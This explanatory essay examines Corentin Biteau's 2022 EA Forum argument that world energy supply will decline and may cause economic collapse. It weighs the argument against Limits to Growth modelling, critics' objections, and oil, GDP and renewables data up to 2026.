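# Corentin Biteau on limits to growth, energy and the risk of collapse

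## What does Biteau argue, and where does the argument come from?

Corentin Biteau is a French developer and a member of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. At the end of August 2022 he published three long posts and a summary on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. The summary, *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), opens with the claim that the world's energy supply will probably shrink over the next few decades and that people should prepare. An energy descent is a lasting decline in the energy available to society, unlike the temporary shortages of the 1970s. Biteau expects economic output to fall with energy. He also thinks some or all societies could collapse, and that effective altruists plan as if this were unlikely.

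Biteau had no training in energy. He first shared the common assumption that depletion was a minor matter and that climate change was the reason to give up fossil fuels. He changed his mind after hearing three Frenchmen speak on the subject: Jean-Marc Jancovici, an engineer who co-founded the think tank The Shift Project, the economist Gaël Giraud, and especially Arthur Keller, who lectures on the weak points of industrial societies. He also relies on two Americans, Nate Hagens, who made the film *The Great Simplification*, and Richard Heinberg, who wrote the book *Power*. Biteau spent more than a year on the posts and wrote a 140-page companion document, but says he did no original calculations. He says he aimed to gather the strongest arguments for the position, so the posts argue for one side more than they survey the field.

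One of Biteau's reviewers, Dave Denkenberger, disagreed with him. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He tends to think that once a technology is on sale, companies will scale it up in time, because an energy shortage would make it enormously profitable. Biteau tends to think that energy prices cannot rise far enough to pay for all the new mines, smelters and nuclear plants. Much of the later dispute comes from this difference.

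### Terms

The argument relies on a few measures from energy economics.

- Primary energy is energy as first captured, before conversion losses. A power station that burns 100 units of coal to make 40 units of electricity uses 100 units of primary energy; solar panels that make the same 40 units use 40.
- Energy intensity is the energy used per unit of GDP. An economy that uses 600 exajoules to produce $100 trillion of output has an intensity of 6 megajoules per dollar.
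- Relative decoupling means that GDP grows faster than energy use, while energy use still rises: GDP up 3%, energy up 1%.
- Absolute decoupling means that GDP grows while energy use falls: GDP up 3%, energy down 1%.
- EROI, or energy return on energy invested, is the energy obtained divided by the energy spent to obtain it. An oil field that yields 20 barrels for every barrel's worth of energy spent has an EROI of 20.

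The share of energy left over for the rest of society is 1 − 1/EROI. That is 95% at an EROI of 20, 80% at 5 and 50% at 2, so a falling EROI does little harm at first and much more later. Primary energy can also fall without an energy descent. For example, it drops when a country replaces coal power with solar, even if nobody has less electricity.

### The argument in four steps

1. Fossil fuels decline, and substitutes arrive too slowly. Companies extract the best deposits first, so the remaining ones cost more to exploit. Biteau expects oil production to decline before 2040, with gas and coal lasting a little longer. Solar panels, wind turbines and reactors all need metals, and the mines, factories and trucks behind them run largely on fossil fuels. Past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. High prices would normally attract investment, but Biteau sees a ceiling: when the energy cost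 share (spending on energy as a percentage of GDP) reaches about 10%, a recession follows. He has since softened his view of renewables.
2. GDP falls with energy. People need energy to make and move almost everything they sell. Biteau accepts that the world has achieved relative decoupling, but considers absolute decoupling very unlikely at a global level. A long decline in energy would then mean a long decline in output.
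3. Contraction destabilises finance, trade and the food supply. Lenders count on growth to get their money back, so a shrinking economy would bring defaults and possibly a financial crash. Diesel trucks and ships carry nearly all goods. Fertiliser made from natural gas feeds an estimated 4 billion people. Biteau fears that the shocks could come too quickly for anyone to adapt.
4. Longtermist plans assume the opposite. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Biteau thinks its supporters picture that future as an "extended present", an industrial civilisation that keeps growing and perhaps spreads to other stars. He thinks an energy descent would rule out the stars, and might also prevent some of the dangers that longtermists worry about, advanced AI among them.

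Biteau's conclusion depends on his claim about supply, because if energy does not become scarce, it hardly matters how tightly GDP depends on it. His claim about longtermists instead concerns what a group of people believe, and he has little evidence for it. When he looked for EA writing on resource limits, he found one forum post from 2016 and some scattered references. That result is about as consistent with a community that examined the problem and dismissed it as with one that never examined it.

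In the third post of *The great energy descent* (2022), Biteau tries to explain why so many specialists would have missed something this large. He partly blames bad data. Oil companies and producing countries have reasons to overstate their reserves, and in 1987 Iraq reported a suspiciously round 100.0 billion barrels. He also blames specialisation. He writes that most economists ignore the energy that the economy runs on, while the scientists who design energy transitions underestimate how hard economies are to change. He is probably partly right, but people would have the same incentives and blind spots if his claim were wrong, so this explanation doesn't support it.

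### The Limits to Growth

The idea that costly resources can choke an economy is old. Its best-known modern statement is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that the Club of Rome, an international think tank, commissioned from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team's computer model, World3, simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five linked parts: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. In a synopsis of the book's 2004 update, Meadows, Randers and Meadows explain that two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, with a delay of 15 to 30 years, and a larger stock of industrial capital produces more output, some of which goes into more capital. Finite farmland and resources limit this growth.

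In the best-known scenario, "business as usual", resource scarcity ends growth. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington 2021) describes how industry has to divert more and more of its capital to extraction as resources become scarcer, which leaves less for food, services and reinvestment. Invented numbers show how this turns growth into decline. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Food and services take 65, replacing worn-out machines takes 20 and extraction takes 5, which leaves 10 for new machines. If extraction comes to need 15, growth stops. If it needs 20, the economy can no longer replace all its worn-out machines unless people eat less or give up services. The next year it has fewer machines and resources that are even harder to extract, so output falls even though plenty of ore and oil is still in the ground.

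The team ran eleven other scenarios for the 1972 book. Doubling the stock of resources only changed the cause of the collapse, from depletion to pollution. Very rapid technical progress prevented a collapse, but the rising cost of the technology still led to declines. Output and welfare held steady only in the "stabilized world" scenario, in which people also chose smaller families and limited industrial production. Herrington explains in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that "collapse" here means later generations would be significantly worse off than earlier ones; this is milder than the collapse in Biteau's darkest scenario.

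Several researchers have since compared the scenarios with real data. Graham Turner did so three times between 2008 and 2014 and found that the world was following the business-as-usual scenario. Herrington compared ten variables with four scenarios, using the 2004 version of the model and data available in 2019. She counted a scenario as a close fit only if its values were within 20% of those observed, its rates of change were within 50%, and its average error over time was within 20%. The closest fits were the scenario with doubled resources and the one with rapid technical progress. Both show growth stopping within a decade or so, but only the doubled-resources scenario goes on to collapse. She could not distinguish between the two from the data, because their curves diverge mainly after 2020.

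The doubled-resources scenario fits Biteau's argument poorly, because the damage in it comes from pollution rather than depletion. A newer study, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023), fits it better. The study used an algorithm to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to match the last 50 years of data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model collapses between 2024 and 2030, again because of resource depletion.

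There are good reasons to doubt those dates. The recalibration cut the model's total error by 18% compared with business as usual, mostly through a better match for industrial output, pollution and services, but the error for human welfare doubled. One fitted value puts 102% of the potential labour force at work, which suggests that the algorithm was matching the curves with unrealistic parameters. The fitted stock of resources also depended on the search's starting value, which is a serious weakness because the size of the stock determines whether depletion or pollution causes the collapse. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's equations hold only while the curves are rising. A later guest blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, adds motor-vehicle production to their chart, but one industry is a weak test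 of a model of the whole world.

The main objection to treating World3 as a forecast, which predates all of these comparisons, is that the model has no prices. The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow pointed this out in the early 1970s. In a real economy, scarcity makes a resource expensive, and buyers then use less of it or switch to something else. William Nordhaus objected that the modellers were doing measurement without data. The modellers answered that they had tried very optimistic assumptions about technology and still got declines, and that they had never meant the scenarios as predictions. The 1972 book did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, as a popular charge against it holds, and every turning point in its graphs lies after 2000. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) instead examines the value judgements built into the choice of scenarios.

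World3 does show that Biteau's mechanism is coherent. In the model, an economy can start to decline because extraction absorbs too much of its investment. But half a century of rising curves cannot establish whether the real economy is near that point, because scenarios with very different endings rise in much the same way beforehand.

### Biteau's probabilities

Biteau put numbers on his claims, after reviewers advised him to and with the warning that he had little experience of doing so.

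| Claim (August 2022) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Oil production peaks before 2030 | 70% |
| Oil production peaks before 2040 | 95% |
| All fossil fuels together peak before 2050 | 93% |
| Renewables and nuclear cannot scale up fast enough to make up for the decline | 95% |
| Energy descent in the next decades | over 85% |
| A long-term energy descent would cause a long-term recession | 95% |
| A great energy-induced financial crisis within 10 years | 70% |
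| A great energy-induced financial crisis within 30 years | 95% |
| Sudden collapse of all nations this century (a figure taken from Hagens) | 20% |
| Humans never colonise other solar systems | 99% |

Multiplying Biteau's probability of an energy descent by the probability of a recession if that descent occurs gives at least 81% for a long recession caused by falling energy supply, which is a very confident forecast for the world economy. Biteau's lists also repeatedly give 95% for claims as different as future steel output and the timing of a financial crisis, so the figure probably means "I am very sure" more than a separate estimate each time. The 20% for universal collapse is much more cautious. Biteau follows Hagens in thinking it likelier that societies would reorganise and get by with less.

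### Reception

Biteau entered the summary in the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism's ideas and work. The judges received 341 submissions and gave awards to 31. Biteau's was one of 20 honourable mentions, worth $1,000 each. The judges liked that it made the case for "a really-big-if-true feature of the world", but thought it engaged weakly with arguments about how the world might adapt, and pointed readers to the comments for more on that. An honourable mention did not mean that the judges endorsed an entry's claims, and some entries in that category had scores from only two judges.

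The most persistent critic in the comments on *The great energy descent (short version)* compared Biteau's project to building an integrated assessment model, a computer model that combines economy, energy and climate, "from scratch without writing down equations". The commenter said that good models of this kind already account for the land that biofuels need and the energy lost in using hydrogen. Biteau replied that he lacked the skills to build a model but could point to bad assumptions in existing ones, such as efficiency gains far beyond any yet observed. Under questioning, he also put his thesis more mildly, saying that energy will become less affordable overall and that this should reduce GDP for a long period.

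In January 2023 the summary came first in a list of the forum's most underrated posts of 2022, published in Lizka (2023), *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable (or underrated)*. Lizka ranked posts by dividing the number of users who had marked a post "most valuable" by the post's karma (its net score from readers' votes) raised to the power 1.5, which strongly favours posts with low karma. A post with 3 such marks and 50 karma would score about five times as high as one with 18 marks and 500 karma. Biteau's post had 3 marks, and Lizka described the exercise as very rough.

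## Is the supply of energy about to shrink?

The supply of energy has not begun to shrink. It reached a record of more than 600 exajoules in 2025, and every source grew, according to the *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) from the Energy Institute, a British professional body. Oil, gas and coal provided 86% of the total. Biteau could still be right, because his claim concerns the coming decades and production would also be at a record just before it declined.

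### The depletion argument

As the largest and most accessible oilfields decline, companies move to deeper water, to the Arctic or to shale, a dense rock they have to fracture to release the oil. Each new barrel takes more drilling, money and energy. Biteau wrote in 2022 that discoveries of conventional oil were at a 70-year low, and that the world extracted about three barrels for each one it found. Conventional output had peaked in 2008, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries. Most of the growth after that came from American shale, where a well loses about 90% of its output within three years, so companies have to keep drilling just to maintain production.

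The energy used to extract oil matters as much as the number of barrels. Biteau cited a study which estimated that oil producers use about 15% of the energy they extract and will use about 50% by 2050. Even if the wells produced as much as before, the rest of society would then get 50 of every 100 barrels instead of 85, a drop of about 40%. For natural gas, that share rises from 6% to 24%, a much smaller loss. Biteau was less sure about coal, which is more plentiful.

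Everyone in the debate accepts that oil is finite, but they disagree about when supply will shrink, because better technology counteracts depletion. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributes the growth of American output to companies getting more oil out of each well. The EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026) reports that output rose in 2025 even though the average price of US crude fell from $77 to $65 a barrel. If extraction were getting much more expensive, the lower price should have held production back.

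Oil production could also peak without scarcity. If drivers switch to electric cars, companies will pump less oil even though plenty remains. Oil demand grew by only 0.65 million barrels a day in 2025, less than half the yearly average for 2010–19, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) treats this as further evidence of a structural slowdown. So a peak before 2030, which Biteau gave a 70% chance, would not by itself confirm an energy descent.

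### The dated predictions

Biteau took most of his dates from governments, companies and surveys. Several are now open to checking.

- World oil output might never regain its level of November 2018. It has. Ovi (2026), in *Record High February World Oil Production*, used EIA data to put output in February 2026 at 86.7 million barrels a day, over 2 million above November 2018. That figure covers crude oil and condensate, a very light oil. On a broader measure of oil supply, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) gives a record of 109 million for September 2025.
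- American output had peaked, in the opinion of nearly two-thirds of the US energy executives whom the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas polled in 2020. They were wrong. Output reached 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024 and 13.6 million in 2025, both records, and the EIA forecasts 14.2 million for 2027.
- The world could be short of 10 million barrels a day by 2025, according to a warning from the oil company Total. The market was oversupplied that year.
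- Russia had peaked in 2019. This may be right. Russian output was flat at 9.9 million barrels a day in 2024 and 2025, but the EIA blames voluntary cuts and the war with Ukraine, so the figures reveal little about the state of the oilfields.
- Saudi Arabia would peak in 2027. It is too early to tell. Saudi output rose from 9.2 to 9.6 million barrels a day in 2025 because the OPEC+ group of exporters relaxed its production limits.
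- Oil supplies to the European Union would fall by 10–20% over the 2030s, compared with 2019. This comes from a report for the French defence ministry, and no present figure can test it. Europe is certainly exposed, since it imports 75% of its oil.

The failed predictions were mostly wrong about American shale, which the world still depends on heavily. Ovi projects that output outside the United States will be only 0.4 million barrels a day higher in December 2027 than in February 2026. If shale declined soon, few other producers could make up for it. Biteau's concern on this point has held up better than his dates.

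### The oil shock of 2026

Oil supply did fall sharply in 2026 because of a war. Fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran broke out in late February and nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to IEA figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

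By October supply was back to 105.4 million barrels a day. The OPEC+ countries were pumping 97% of their pre-war volume, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026), although attacks on tankers continued and some ships crossed the strait with their tracking signals off. The IEA expects supply to average 4.8 million barrels a day less in 2026 than in 2025, then rise by 6.6 million to 108.1 million in 2027, according to 崔's *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (2026). That would be 1.8 million above the 2025 level.

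The Gulf's oil stayed in the ground, and producers resumed selling it once ships could collect it. Depleted fields don't recover like this. Brent crude, the international benchmark, still cost nearly $96 a barrel in mid-November, so a high price is poor evidence of depletion.

### The objection from futures prices

A commenter on *The great energy descent (short version)* asked why oil traders did not share Biteau's worry. Traders can buy futures, contracts that fix a price today for oil delivered later. A trader who expected oil to become scarce could buy oil for delivery in ten years and expect to sell it at a large profit. If enough traders did this, the futures price would rise until the profit disappeared. But oil for delivery in ten years cost less than oil for delivery the next month, so either traders were missing an opportunity or they did not expect scarcity within ten years.

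Biteau replied that the price of oil also depends on expected demand, on OPEC's decisions and on what producers say about their reserves. The recovery from the pandemic and the loss of Russian exports had raised prices at the time, and traders may have expected both effects to pass. He also thought traders care mostly about the short term, and noted that the IEA had repeatedly failed to predict prices. The commenter answered that nobody can trade on an IEA forecast, so the IEA's record is a poor guide to how well markets predict, and that experts had repeatedly announced peak oil too early. The commenter acknowledged that few people trade contracts so far ahead, which makes the prices of those contracts less informative.

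Biteau's claim that energy prices cannot rise very far before the economy contracts gives him a better reply. If that is true, oil could become scarce without staying expensive, because people would be too poor to bid up its price. Low futures prices would then be compatible with an energy descent. But this defence also means that prices can hardly support his view. And until the war, the traders' expectations had been fairly accurate, with US crude at $65 in 2025.

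### Why Biteau doubted the substitutes

Solar panels, wind turbines and reactors mainly produce electricity, which makes up about a fifth of final energy use. Biteau's doubts were mostly about the energy used in other forms.

Biteau's main example was trucks, because diesel trucks carry food, ore and even solar panels. Batteries hold far less energy per kilogram than diesel, so a long-distance electric truck needs a very heavy battery. When a commenter pointed out that Volvo already sold electric trucks with a range of 300–400 km, Biteau raised his estimate of what they could do. He then worried more about how long it would take to build enough of them, and guessed that electric trucks would need at least 20 to 30 years to make up 70–80% of the fleet.

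Making steel and cement requires very high heat, which comes mostly from coal and gas. Hydrogen can replace coal in steelmaking, but it takes energy to produce, and Biteau says only about 38% of that energy remains usable after all the conversions. Smelters also last 20 to 50 years, so their owners have little reason to replace them early. Fertiliser makers need hydrogen too, which they get from natural gas.

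Biteau also wrote in *The great energy descent (short version)* that metal supplies face delays, because a mine takes 7 to 15 years to go from exploration to production. Since mining needs energy, he feared a vicious circle in which less energy means less metal, and less metal means fewer solar panels and batteries.

Denkenberger, the ALLFED co-founder who reviewed the posts, thought metals were a much weaker limit. Iron, aluminium and silicon are so common that companies could extract them from ordinary rock, and they are enough to make wind turbines, solar cells and some forms of storage. Biteau answered that ordinary rock takes more energy to process, because it contains only about a fifth as much aluminium as ore does. They agree that more energy would mean more metal. The metal shortage is therefore mostly a consequence of the energy shortage Biteau predicts, so it is not independent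 evidence for that prediction. Denkenberger's point does not solve the separate problem that mines take years to open.

Denkenberger and Biteau also disagreed about how readily companies would scale up a technology for making vehicle fuel. Denkenberger suggested making liquid fuel from crop and logging waste, much as Germany made it from coal in the Second World War. Biteau had found no commercial facility that did this with such waste and would not count on one. The lack of facilities was a fair reason for caution when he wrote, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if oil became expensive, because investors have little reason to build them while oil is cheap.

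### The Finnish report on metals

Biteau's most important source on the limits of renewables was a 2021 report by Simon Michaux, a geologist at the Geological Survey of Finland (GTK). Michaux calculated that replacing fossil fuels completely would require, among other things, 221,594 additional power stations, almost five times the 46,423 that existed in 2018. He concluded that the world had neither the time nor the resources to do this within a few decades, and that people would probably have to use much less of everything.

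The number of power stations needed is less alarming than it looks. By Michaux's count, it takes 213 average solar farms to replace one average coal-fired plant, but a solar farm is small and far simpler to build because it consists of rows of identical panels.

The amount of metal needed is a more serious problem, and it depends heavily on how much electricity must be stored. Solar power is weakest in winter, and Michaux assumed that batteries would have to store about a month's worth of electricity to compensate. A commenter on Biteau's first post argued that this assumption greatly inflated the mineral totals, and that Michaux's own figures showed enough minerals without it.

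The commenter's main alternative was to build more panels and turbines than an average day requires. Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity each season, and its solar panels make 140 in summer and 60 in winter. It could store 40 units for six months, or it could build two-thirds more panels and make 233 units in summer and 100 in winter. It would waste the summer surplus or sell it cheaply, and would need batteries only for nights and cloudy spells, perhaps two days' worth. Wind also helps because it blows hardest in winter, as Denkenberger pointed out.

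Long-distance power lines further reduce the need for storage, since they lose only about 3% of the electricity per 1,000 km. Countries can also store energy without much metal by pumping water uphill and letting it run back through turbines. Michaux had dismissed this for lack of sites, but according to the commenter he relied on a study of Singapore, which is nearly flat. The Australian engineer Andrew Blakers has mapped sites away from rivers with over 100 times the capacity the world would need. Michaux replied that filling the reservoirs would take water equal to half of humanity's annual use. The commenter answered that they need filling only once, which would take 2% of annual use each year if spread over 25 years, plus whatever evaporates.

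Biteau also cited two other studies to support the need for long storage. One found that even a grid spanning Europe and North Africa would need a month of storage, and the other called for up to seven weeks as well as a large surplus of generators. The need for seasonal storage is therefore still partly in dispute, but batteries are a bad way to meet it. Biteau wrote in *The great energy descent (short version)* that making a battery takes 100 times as much energy as it can hold. A battery charged every day for eight years delivers about 3,000 times what it can hold, so making it takes only about 3% of the energy it delivers. If it is charged once a year, it delivers only eight times what it can hold, which is less than the energy used to make it. A plan that relies on batteries for the winter will therefore look impossible however much metal there is.

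The other major criticism is that not all of today's energy supply needs replacing, because a renewable system could do the same work with much less primary energy. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, and about two-thirds of the world's energy supply is now wasted as heat, according to the think tank Ember, a partner in the Energy Institute's review. Using hydrogen would reduce the energy saved, so the total saving depends on how much of industry can use electricity directly.

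### What Biteau changed his mind about

Biteau accepted much of this. In a comment on *The great energy descent (short version)*, written at the end of 2022 or later, he said that renewables had improved faster than almost anyone had expected and that he had underestimated how well societies could adapt. He now thought a transition in which energy use keeps growing was more likely than he had before. In September 2023 or later, he replied to the criticism of Michaux that he had not known of so many flaws and had less confidence in the report. He gave no new figures in either comment, but his original 95% probability that renewables and nuclear power cannot make up for the decline no longer fits what he says.

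Biteau's worry shifted from 2050 to the nearer future. He now argued that oil could become scarce before the world had replaced the trucks, steelworks and fertiliser plants that depend on fossil fuels, which would make the intervening years dangerous.

Solar output grew by 30% in 2025. Solar and wind together supplied 3.3% of primary energy that year, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), while Biteau gave 1.36% for 2019. So far they have mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. Energy from oil, gas and coal grew by 6 exajoules in 2025, more than half of the total increase.

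If oil output fell by 2% a year, the world would lose about 4 exajoules of oil in the first year. Solar power grew by about 2.3 exajoules in 2025, enough electricity to replace about 7 exajoules of fuel if used in electric vehicles. By this rough calculation, one year's growth in solar could more than cover the loss, but only if people already owned enough electric vehicles and machines to use the electricity.

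Battery storage is growing even faster than solar, from a low base. Capacity rose by 66% in 2025 to 302 gigawatts, nearly half of it in China, according to KPMG's *global energy demand continues to grow despite record renewable energy expansion* (2026). If all these batteries could run at full power for four hours, they would store enough electricity to meet world demand for about 20 minutes. Covering two days would take roughly 150 times as much storage, and covering a month over 2,000 times as much. The consultancy Kearney, another partner in the Energy Institute's review, warns that grids and storage are not keeping pace with generation.

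The evidence on trucks is less direct. China's use of petrol and diesel has fallen for two years, and Xinhua reported that the IEA lists electrification among the reasons demand for road fuel was slow to recover in 2026. Neither fact shows how many heavy trucks are electric. Diesel use can also fall because factories and builders have less to move.

The war of 2026 came close to the kind of disruption that Biteau now fears, though from a different cause. Within weeks it cut the oil supply by as much as a 2% annual decline would in about four years. Nobody could replace trucks or refineries that quickly, so consumers used less oil, 5 million barrels a day less in the second quarter than a year earlier. Countries and companies also drew on their stocks, which fell by 462 million barrels from the start of the war to the end of October. Diesel remained scarce in November even though crude oil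 was plentiful again. This supports Biteau's view that replacement is too slow to help in a sudden crisis. A geological decline would give people more time to replace their machines, but they could not rely on stocks to cover the loss, because production would not recover.

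## Must the economy shrink if energy does?

GDP can grow while energy use falls, as long as energy intensity (the energy used per unit of GDP) falls faster. The growth rate of GDP is roughly the growth rate of energy use plus the yearly percentage fall in intensity. If energy use falls by 1% a year and intensity falls by 2%, GDP grows by about 1% a year. After 30 years, the world would use 26% less energy and produce 36% more. If intensity fell by only 0.5% a year, GDP would be 14% smaller after 30 years.

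The actual improvement in energy intensity has mostly been between 1% and 2% a year. Robin, a commenter on *The great energy descent (short version)* whose job involves integrated assessment models, pointed out that world energy use per person had risen by about 12% in four decades while GDP per person had more than doubled. That implies an improvement of at least 1.4% a year. In 2025 energy use grew by less than 2% and world GDP by about 3%, so intensity improved by more than 1%. The IEA estimated the improvement at 1.8%, up from about 1% in 2024.

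Biteau and his critics therefore disagree about how energy intensity would change if energy became scarce. Biteau says that efficiency gains have slowed over the last 50 years and have a physical limit. A poorer economy might also replace its old machines less often. But expensive energy gives people a strong reason to save it. Americans used about as much energy in 1985 as in 1973, just before the first oil shock, but their GDP was about 40% higher. They had some easy options, such as replacing oil-fired power stations with coal and gas, and Biteau stresses that growth never returned to the rates of the 1950s and 1960s. But the economy still grew, whereas he predicts a long contraction.

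### Does energy drive growth?

Biteau's main evidence that the economy must shrink if energy does is a 2014 paper by Gaël Giraud and Zeynep Kahraman, which covers 33 countries from 1970 to 2011. They estimated that 1% less primary energy goes with about 0.6–0.7% less GDP, and found that GDP depended more on energy than on capital or labour. Robin noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed, and Biteau admitted he had missed this.

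Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't imply that GDP must shrink. Energy use has lately grown by perhaps 1.5% a year, which on this estimate would explain about 1 point of the world's 3% growth, leaving 2 points from other sources. If energy use instead fell by 1% a year, that would subtract about 0.65 points, and GDP would still grow by more than 1%. To conclude that GDP must shrink, Biteau also has to claim that the other sources of growth would disappear.

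He finds support for that in a dispute over economists' omission of energy from their models. In the standard models, output depends on capital and labour, and economists attribute whatever these don't explain to technology. Robert Ayres, Benjamin Warr and others added energy and found that the unexplained part largely disappeared. If they are right, much of what economists call technical progress comes from people using more energy, or using it better. Robin objected that both this work and Giraud's cover only the period before renewables supplied a notable share of energy.

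The direction of causation is also in dispute. Energy use and GDP move together closely, but in the 2020 pandemic people used less energy because governments had closed much of the economy. Another commenter, timunderwood, said that spending on fast food or clothes might follow GDP almost as closely, since people cut back on both in a recession. Biteau answered that energy differs from clothes because everyone needs it to produce everything else. He accepted that causation probably runs both ways but wasn't sure this changed much. But if recessions cause part of the fall in energy use, the correlation overstates how much GDP would fall when energy becomes scarce.

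### Decoupling from energy and from carbon

Biteau accepts that some rich countries have grown while using less energy. He doubts that the world can copy them, because they have moved into services and import goods that other countries use energy to make. Researchers can add that energy to the importing country's total, but he says they usually leave out the energy used to build the foreign factories and roads. The world as a whole cannot import goods from elsewhere, and its energy use is still rising, so absolute decoupling is not happening globally. It is harder to tell whether it could happen, because the world has not yet had to manage for decades with less energy.

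Much of the recent debate is about carbon emissions rather than energy use. A country that replaces coal with solar power can cut its emissions without using less electricity, so neither falling emissions nor missed climate targets prove whether GDP can grow on less energy.

Timothée Parrique's *A response to Jonathan Aldred* (2026) deals mostly with carbon and materials. Parrique is an economist who favours degrowth, a deliberate reduction of production in rich countries. Aldred, an economist at Cambridge, had argued in *Degrowth as climate policy* that the material size of an economy is different from the value of its output, and that no universal law ties the two together. Parrique grants that the link can loosen but thinks people exaggerate how far it has. For example, Romania cut the emissions on its territory by 75% between 1990 and 2023, but the emissions from producing what the average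 Romanian consumes rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 in 2023.

Parrique's point about GDP revisions does bear on energy. Statisticians revise how they calculate GDP, usually by counting more activities. If they add one that uses little energy, the economy appears to decouple even though nothing physical has changed. Parrique cites a 2024 study by Gregor Semieniuk, in which 10–15% of countries switched between relative decoupling and its opposite over a decade, depending on which version of GDP he used. Small differences between energy growth and GDP growth are therefore weak evidence for either side. A slight fall in GDP during an energy descent would be weak evidence too.

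Aldred also questioned why a future with 10% decoupling and no growth should be less realistic than one with 4% decoupling and a 6% contraction. Parrique considers both unlikely, because technology is unlikely to deliver the first and voters are unlikely to accept the second. In a 2024 paper, he and Cuny calculated that the European Union would have to improve its carbon efficiency two to four times faster to meet its 2030 climate target while growing by 2% a year. If efficiency improved only as fast as in the 2010s, GDP would have to shrink by 2% a year. This arithmetic resembles the energy identity, except that an economy can in principle bring its carbon emissions close to zero but will always need some energy.

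Parrique's essay cites a "frugal generation" scenario from ADEME, the French environment agency, in which people travel 26% less and make half their trips on foot or by bicycle. GDP contracts for almost a decade and then grows again. By 2050 it is 5.7% below the business-as-usual forecast, which amounts to about four lost years of growth. Parrique uses this to argue that the transition would not boost growth, but the loss is far smaller than anything Biteau fears. However, ADEME assumed a planned change, and an unexpected loss of energy would probably do more economic damage.

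### The MEDEAS model

Biteau knew of only one model, MEDEAS, that seriously accounted for his concerns. It simulates falling energy returns, the materials and energy needed to build a new energy system, and climate damage, all of which can reduce GDP in the model. He shows four runs.

| Limits on energy | Climate damage | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Levels off, then declines |
| Yes | No | Levels off, then declines |
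| No | Yes | Levels off, then declines |
| No | No | Keeps growing |

According to Biteau, most integrated assessment models resemble the last run. In MEDEAS either problem is enough to end growth, so its assumptions about climate damage matter as much as those about energy. Denkenberger thought the model gave too much weight to climate damage and land use, and made efficiency and renewables grow too slowly.

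In the comments on *The great energy descent (short version)*, Robin criticised the economics of the MEDEAS model. It assumes a fixed demand for energy and calculates that supply cannot meet it, whereas real buyers use less as prices rise. It also assumes that recycling rates cannot increase. Robin accepted the model as support for the idea that scarcity holds GDP back, but not for any particular estimate of how much. Biteau called these important limitations.

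He asked in return which models avoid the opposite faults. Besides assuming optimistic efficiency gains, he said, the usual ones take GDP as given and leave out how long it takes to open mines. Robin replied that good models don't take GDP as given, and that it is easy to list what a model omits but hard to know which omissions matter. MEDEAS has the same weakness as World3. Physical scarcity drives the switch to other fuels in the model, so it largely assumes the answer to the disputed question of how people respond to prices.

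### The 10% rule

Biteau's rule of thumb is that a recession follows when the energy cost share reaches about 8–10%. He adds that a jump in oil prices preceded or accompanied 10 of the 12 American recessions since the Second World War. His best source is a 2016 paper by Florian Fizaine and Victor Court, who estimated American energy spending back to 1850. Using data for 1960–2010, they calculated that the US economy stops growing when it spends more than 11% of GDP on energy, after allowing for investment, population and unemployment. Their tests also suggested that high energy spending came before slow growth, not the other way round.

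The estimate rests on only a handful of sharp rises in energy spending over those 50 years. Fizaine and Court also found that Americans spent a large share of GDP on energy between 1850 and 1945. Growth was slower then than after the war, but the United States still became the world's largest economy.

Biteau sees the financial crisis of 2008 as a third oil shock. The combined oil output of the Middle East, Europe and North America fell by 4% between 2004 and 2007, and the price rose from $20 a barrel in 2002 to $140 in 2008. Expensive fuel leaves households with less money for their mortgages, so it may well have made the crisis worse, but it doesn't explain why banks had lent so much to people who could not repay. Oil also averaged over $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2013, and the world economy kept growing, although the euro area had a recession.

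The year 2022 is a better test. Biteau put the world's energy cost share at about 6.5% in 2021 and 13% in 2022. The second figure may be too high, since the IEA later estimated that consumers spent nearly $10 trillion on energy that year, or roughly 10% of world GDP. The rule predicts a recession at either figure, but world GDP grew by about 3% in both 2022 and 2023.

Part of the explanation is that when a war raises the price of gas, the money buyers lose goes to producers, who can spend it. The world as a whole becomes much poorer only if it has to use more workers and machines to get the same energy. Depletion would have that effect, so the events of 2022 disprove the rule but not Biteau's underlying concern.

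The speed at which energy's cost share rises also matters. Denkenberger put the share at about 8% of GDP and asked what would happen if it doubled over 30 years. Spending on everything else would fall from 92% of GDP to 84%, a loss of about 9%, or 0.3% a year. An economy that otherwise grew by 2% a year would still have about 65% more to spend on everything else after those 30 years. If the share doubled in a single year, and the extra spending all went on real costs, spending on everything else would fall by the whole 9% at once.

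Biteau objected that energy matters more than its share of spending suggests, because its price also affects the price of transport and everything carried by truck. Denkenberger doubted that this multiplies the loss in the long run. He compared it with a carbon tax, which people pay partly through fuel and partly through other goods, but whose total cost doesn't exceed the tax. But a hospital that spends 2% of its budget on electricity would lose far more than 2% of its value if it had none, so energy's share of spending is a poor guide to the harm from a sudden, large cut.

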